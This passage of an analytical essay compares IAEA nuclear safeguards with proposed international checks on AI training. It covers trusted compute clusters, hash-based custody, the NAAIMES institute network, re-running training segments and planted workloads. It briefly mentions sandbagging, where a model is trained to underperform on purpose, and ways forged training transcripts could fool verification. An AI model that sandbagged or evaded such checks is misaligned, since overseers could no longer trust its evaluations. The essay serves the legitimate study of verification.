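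The IAEA asks an accused government to trust analysts who do not know which country's dust they are testing. With Shavit's cluster or Harack and colleagues' data centre, the government would instead trust a computer that its own engineers have inspected. That is better for the government if the engineers can tell whether the computer has been compromised, but Harack and colleagues concede that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

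### One facility, many institutes, or both

An international body could have its own data centre, much as the IAEA has Seibersdorf. It would need only one well-guarded copy of each company's files, and its staff would answer to no single government. But the host country could seize the data centre. Harack and colleagues list the location of such hardware among the main choices governments would have to make, partly because it affects what happens if one of them withdraws.

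A network of national institutes would be quicker to set up because several institutes already exist. Each government would also have at least one set of experts it trusted. But every institute that receives a model's weights is another place from which someone could steal them. If each institute had a 2 per cent chance of a theft in a given year, ten institutes holding the same weights would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one theft.

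In a mixed arrangement, the weights could stay in the jointly run data centre while national institutes sent it their own tests. Harack and colleagues lean towards this approach, and want states to develop their own tests and keep parts of them secret so that nobody can train a model to pass them. Two rival institutes could then give independent opinions on the same weights without either having a copy. If someone had tampered with the data centre, though, both opinions would be wrong. A second centre in another country would protect against that, but would require a second copy of the weights.

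The mixed arrangement looks the most promising, mainly because whoever judges a model doesn't also have to hold it. The IAEA can't separate those roles with swipes, because a laboratory has to have the cloth to measure it.

### What government institutes already do together

The closest existing practice is joint testing by government AI institutes. Their network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a 2025 meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. NAAIMES (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They met again in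 Seoul in 2026, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026).

China is not a member, although Shavit's example of a useful agreement is one between the American and Chinese governments. Eight of the ten members are the United States, its treaty allies or the European Union. The IAEA's laboratories are concentrated in a few countries, but they include Chinese and Russian ones.

In the first joint exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model from Meta whose weights anyone can download. They used three public sets of questions, covering school mathematics, reading comprehension, and general knowledge in several languages. Their experts met every week, and each team recorded its choices, such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers and how long they could be. The International Network of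 AI Safety Institutes reported that this record let members compare their approaches and discuss how differences in method had affected the results. The teams also ran the tests on two software platforms to learn how to make the platforms work together.

According to NAAIMES's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), the second exercise looked at how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third dealt with agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks using other software. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to NAAIMES's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). For both exercises, NAAIMES lists nine of the ten members as participants, all except the United States.

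These exercises resemble the nuclear laboratories' comparison rounds, except that there is no certified value for Llama's mathematical ability, so the institutes could find out whether their results agreed but not whose were right.

Small disagreements between institutes would matter under an agreement. Suppose two institutes each ask a model 1,000 questions, drawn separately from the same large set, and get scores of 90 and 92 per cent. Chance could easily produce that gap, which is about one and a half times its standard error. But if the agreement banned models scoring above 91 per cent, only one institute would find a violation. Negotiators would have to fix the settings, the number of questions and the margin of error in advance.

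The institutes' testing was also easier because each could download an identical copy of the model. But companies choose who may examine their unreleased models. Anthropic gave Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected organisations. According to tomsmilton's commentary *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. If that is right, no third government could have checked what the American and British testers found.

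### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants governments to agree on independent checks during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails" for a planned Manchester Compact. Under these, humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks, and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

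The plan does not identify the independent experts. They could come from government institutes, private auditors or an international body, and the choice matters because a Chinese company would probably react very differently to a British government analyst than to a UN one. The checks would also cover how developers manage risk, which is a broader and vaguer question than whether a training run stayed under a limit.

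Britain has offered other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which is also due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The offer is valuable to governments that have no testers of their own, but it could make the world depend on one country's institute, much as the IAEA came to depend on the US Air Force laboratory. NAAIMES expects demand for testing to grow and has published best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators.

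### Custody is easier, secrecy is harder

A digital file is much easier to protect from being swapped than a cotton cloth. Anyone who receives the file can calculate its hash and compare the result with the hash recorded at the start. If the company signed that hash with a secret digital key, the company will struggle to claim that someone substituted another file.

Exact copying also helps with second opinions, because two institutes can analyse identical copies of a digital file without using up any of the evidence. Two laboratories that receive swipe cloths from the same kit each analyse a different cloth.

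But a matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since someone calculated the hash. If a company has altered its chips so that they record false weights, the institutes will receive exact copies of the false weights. Shavit assumes that a government with unlimited access to a chip could defeat its security features. Inspectors would therefore have to examine the sampled chips for physical damage, on site or after moving them to a neutral location.

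Code numbers, which hide the origin of a swipe, would do little to hide the origin of AI evidence. Few companies can train the largest models, and an analyst who can run a model may recognise whose it is after asking it a few questions. Program code can also reveal its owner through its style or the names of internal tools.

A leak would also do far more harm. A leaked swipe result may embarrass a government, but the swipe itself is worthless to anyone else. Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself and can run it, modify it and pass it on, and Shavit notes that nobody can detect the copying. An analyst who secretly copied a banned model would spread what the agreement was meant to stop.

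This is why the proposals are designed to keep analysts from seeing the files. If the trusted cluster gives only a pass or a fail, each test releases at most one bit of information. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights contains 16 trillion bits, so a dishonest tester could not steal it even with a million tests. But a few hundred well-chosen tests could still reveal something short and valuable, such as a setting that made training much more efficient.

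The company will therefore want to inspect the tests before they run, but the testers will want to keep them secret. Harack and colleagues suggest "meta-evaluations", which would show that a private test does what its author claims and nothing else. They accept that these may never be perfect. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more optimistic and argues that new tools could make governance credible without exposing states' or firms' secrets.

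### Planted workloads

The equivalent of the IAEA's blind control samples would be a set of training records in which the organisers have hidden a violation. They might take a real training transcript, with its owner's permission, and replace one batch of data with another. An institute that approved the altered transcript would have to explain why it missed the change.

Planted workloads would be easy to copy, and they would expose some errors faster than control swipes do. A stray particle may spoil one sample in a hundred, but a mistake in a program usually affects every file of the same kind, so a single planted workload could reveal it. Making a convincing one is harder, because a small training run would stand out among records from the largest models, and creating a large run just for the test could cost millions of dollars.

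As with swipes, controls would not catch an institute that lied only about one country. The institute could also cheat at less risk than a laboratory analysing coded swipes, because if it recognised a company's model, it would know whose evidence it was falsifying.

### Two institutes re-run the same training

Suppose a company in one country reports a training run of 1,000 segments, each with 100 updates to the weights. The agreement forbids a certain kind of training data. Institutes in two other countries, working on separate secure clusters, both check segment 412.

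The company supplies the checkpoint from the start of the segment, the data and settings for the 100 updates, and the checkpoint from the end. Both institutes confirm that the files match the hashes the company filed months earlier. Each then loads the first checkpoint, repeats the updates and measures how far its own final weights are from the company's:

d = ‖W′ − W‖

W stands for the company's final weights and W′ for the institute's. To calculate d, the institute squares the difference for every weight, adds the squares and takes the square root. Even an honest re-run rarely gives exactly zero, because small hardware variations change the results slightly and the changes build up. The agreement therefore needs a tolerance. Suppose honest re-runs of this length normally give between 0.5 and 0.9, and the tolerance is 1. One institute gets 0.7 and the other 0.8, so both pass the segment.

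Their agreement is good evidence that the declared data and settings lead from the first checkpoint to the second. It also makes it unlikely that the pass resulted from one institute's mistake or lie. If the company had used a lot of forbidden data in segment 412 and left it out of the transcript, the re-run should not have matched the second checkpoint. A small amount might have changed the weights so little that the re-run stayed within the tolerance.

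The result gives almost no information about the other 999 segments. If the company had falsified 50 of them, and re-running a falsified segment always exposed it, checking 10 segments at random would give about a 40 per cent chance of catching the company. For a 90 per cent chance, the institutes would have to check about 45.

Checking more segments creates more false alarms. If each segment from an honest company has a 1 per cent chance of exceeding the tolerance, the company has a 36 per cent chance of failing at least one of 45 checks. Counting a failure only when both institutes find the same segment over the tolerance would help, but by less than if their results were independent. Both compare their results with the same original run, so if that run happened to drift unusually far, both will measure a large distance.

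A company might also construct a false transcript that passes verification. The verification method comes from research on proving who trained a model, and Shavit reports that other researchers had already found ways to fool the original version. An international agreement would face a harder problem, because a government might be willing to spend more on a forgery than the training cost. Shavit suggests making companies file hashes of their data and settings before training starts, when they cannot yet know which weights the chips will record.

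Both institutes could also get the same wrong result if they use the same software and the same manufacturer's chips, because a hidden flaw in either would affect both. Re-running segments, no matter how many, would also not reveal a second training run on chips that the company never declared.

Suppose the second institute gets a distance of 5 instead of 0.8. Both institutes have confirmed the hashes, so they know they started from the same files. They can swap clusters and repeat the work. If the first institute's staff now get the large distance on the second cluster, its hardware or software is probably at fault. If the second institute's staff still get it on the first cluster, they have probably set up the re-run differently. The institutes can settle the matter without going back to the country concerned, whereas the IAEA often has to go back.

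### How much could they check?

Shavit calculated that a training run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would take a single H100, a widely used AI chip, 1.47 million days. Re-running 45 of 1,000 segments would take 4.5 per cent of that, or about 66,000 chip-days. An institute with 1,000 such chips would need 66 days, so it could check five or six runs of this size a year. Shavit assumes that the chips work continuously at full speed. In practice they don't, so the institute could check fewer runs than this.

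Each institute might also need several clusters, because Shavit recommends a separate one for each type of chip. Companies would face costs too, because they would have to store enormous checkpoints until the inspectors had finished. Shavit thought that companies would accept a 1 per cent increase in training costs much more readily than a 20 per cent increase.

Skilled staff may be harder to find than chips. An analyst must be able to tell a forged transcript from a badly kept one, and most people with that skill work for AI companies. According to tomsmilton, the British institute has recruited people from American developers to work in government for a period, after which they can support British start-ups. This is a sensible way to get expertise, but a foreign company might not want its future competitors examining its weights.

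### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

The published proposals borrow mostly from the IAEA's inspections and accounting. The parallels with its laboratories rest on inference from how swipe analysis works:

| AI practice | Nuclear counterpart | Where the parallel comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a random sample of chips | Inspecting declared nuclear material | Baker |
| Listing all the hardware in a data centre | Listing all the nuclear material at a plant | Krawec |
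| Keeping some detection methods secret | The IAEA's undisclosed methods | Shavit |
| Two institutes re-running one segment | Two laboratories searching cloths from one kit | Inference |
| Planted workloads | Blind control samples | Inference |
| A network of AI institutes | The IAEA's laboratory network | Inference |

Krawec reports that critics often dismiss an "IAEA for AI" as unworkable because of differences in technology, enforcement and the role of states. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues more specifically that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm against objective standards, while there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI before they happen. Researchers are trying to work out what goes on inside a model, but their methods do not yet give conclusive evidence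 that all experts would accept.

The objection holds for tests of what a model can do, because a model's score depends on how the tester asks the question, while a uranium atom has the same mass in every laboratory. A developer can also train a model to do badly on purpose (sandbagging), which Harack and colleagues list as an open challenge. The objection is much weaker for a re-run, where two institutes can measure the same distance and compare it with the same tolerance. An agreement that limited computation or training data could therefore use something like the IAEA's laboratories, but one that banned dangerous abilities would first need better tests.

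The IAEA also has an advantage in that nuclear work unavoidably leaves dust, while training a model leaves no such residue. If the chips keep no records, or their owner destroys them, an inspector who arrives a year later may have nothing to analyse. Governments would therefore have to agree to create the evidence before they needed it. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data centre computation would not be verifiable today but could be after five years of serious effort.

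Baker is cautiously optimistic that such preparations could reduce most of the problems to a size that governments have managed before. Nuclear safeguards also started small, with research reactors, and expanded as states got used to them. But for two decades the system concentrated on declared sites, and Iraq came close to building a bomb in buildings next to those inspectors were visiting. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if its analysts re-ran training from declared data centres while a government trained a forbidden model on chips nobody had counted.
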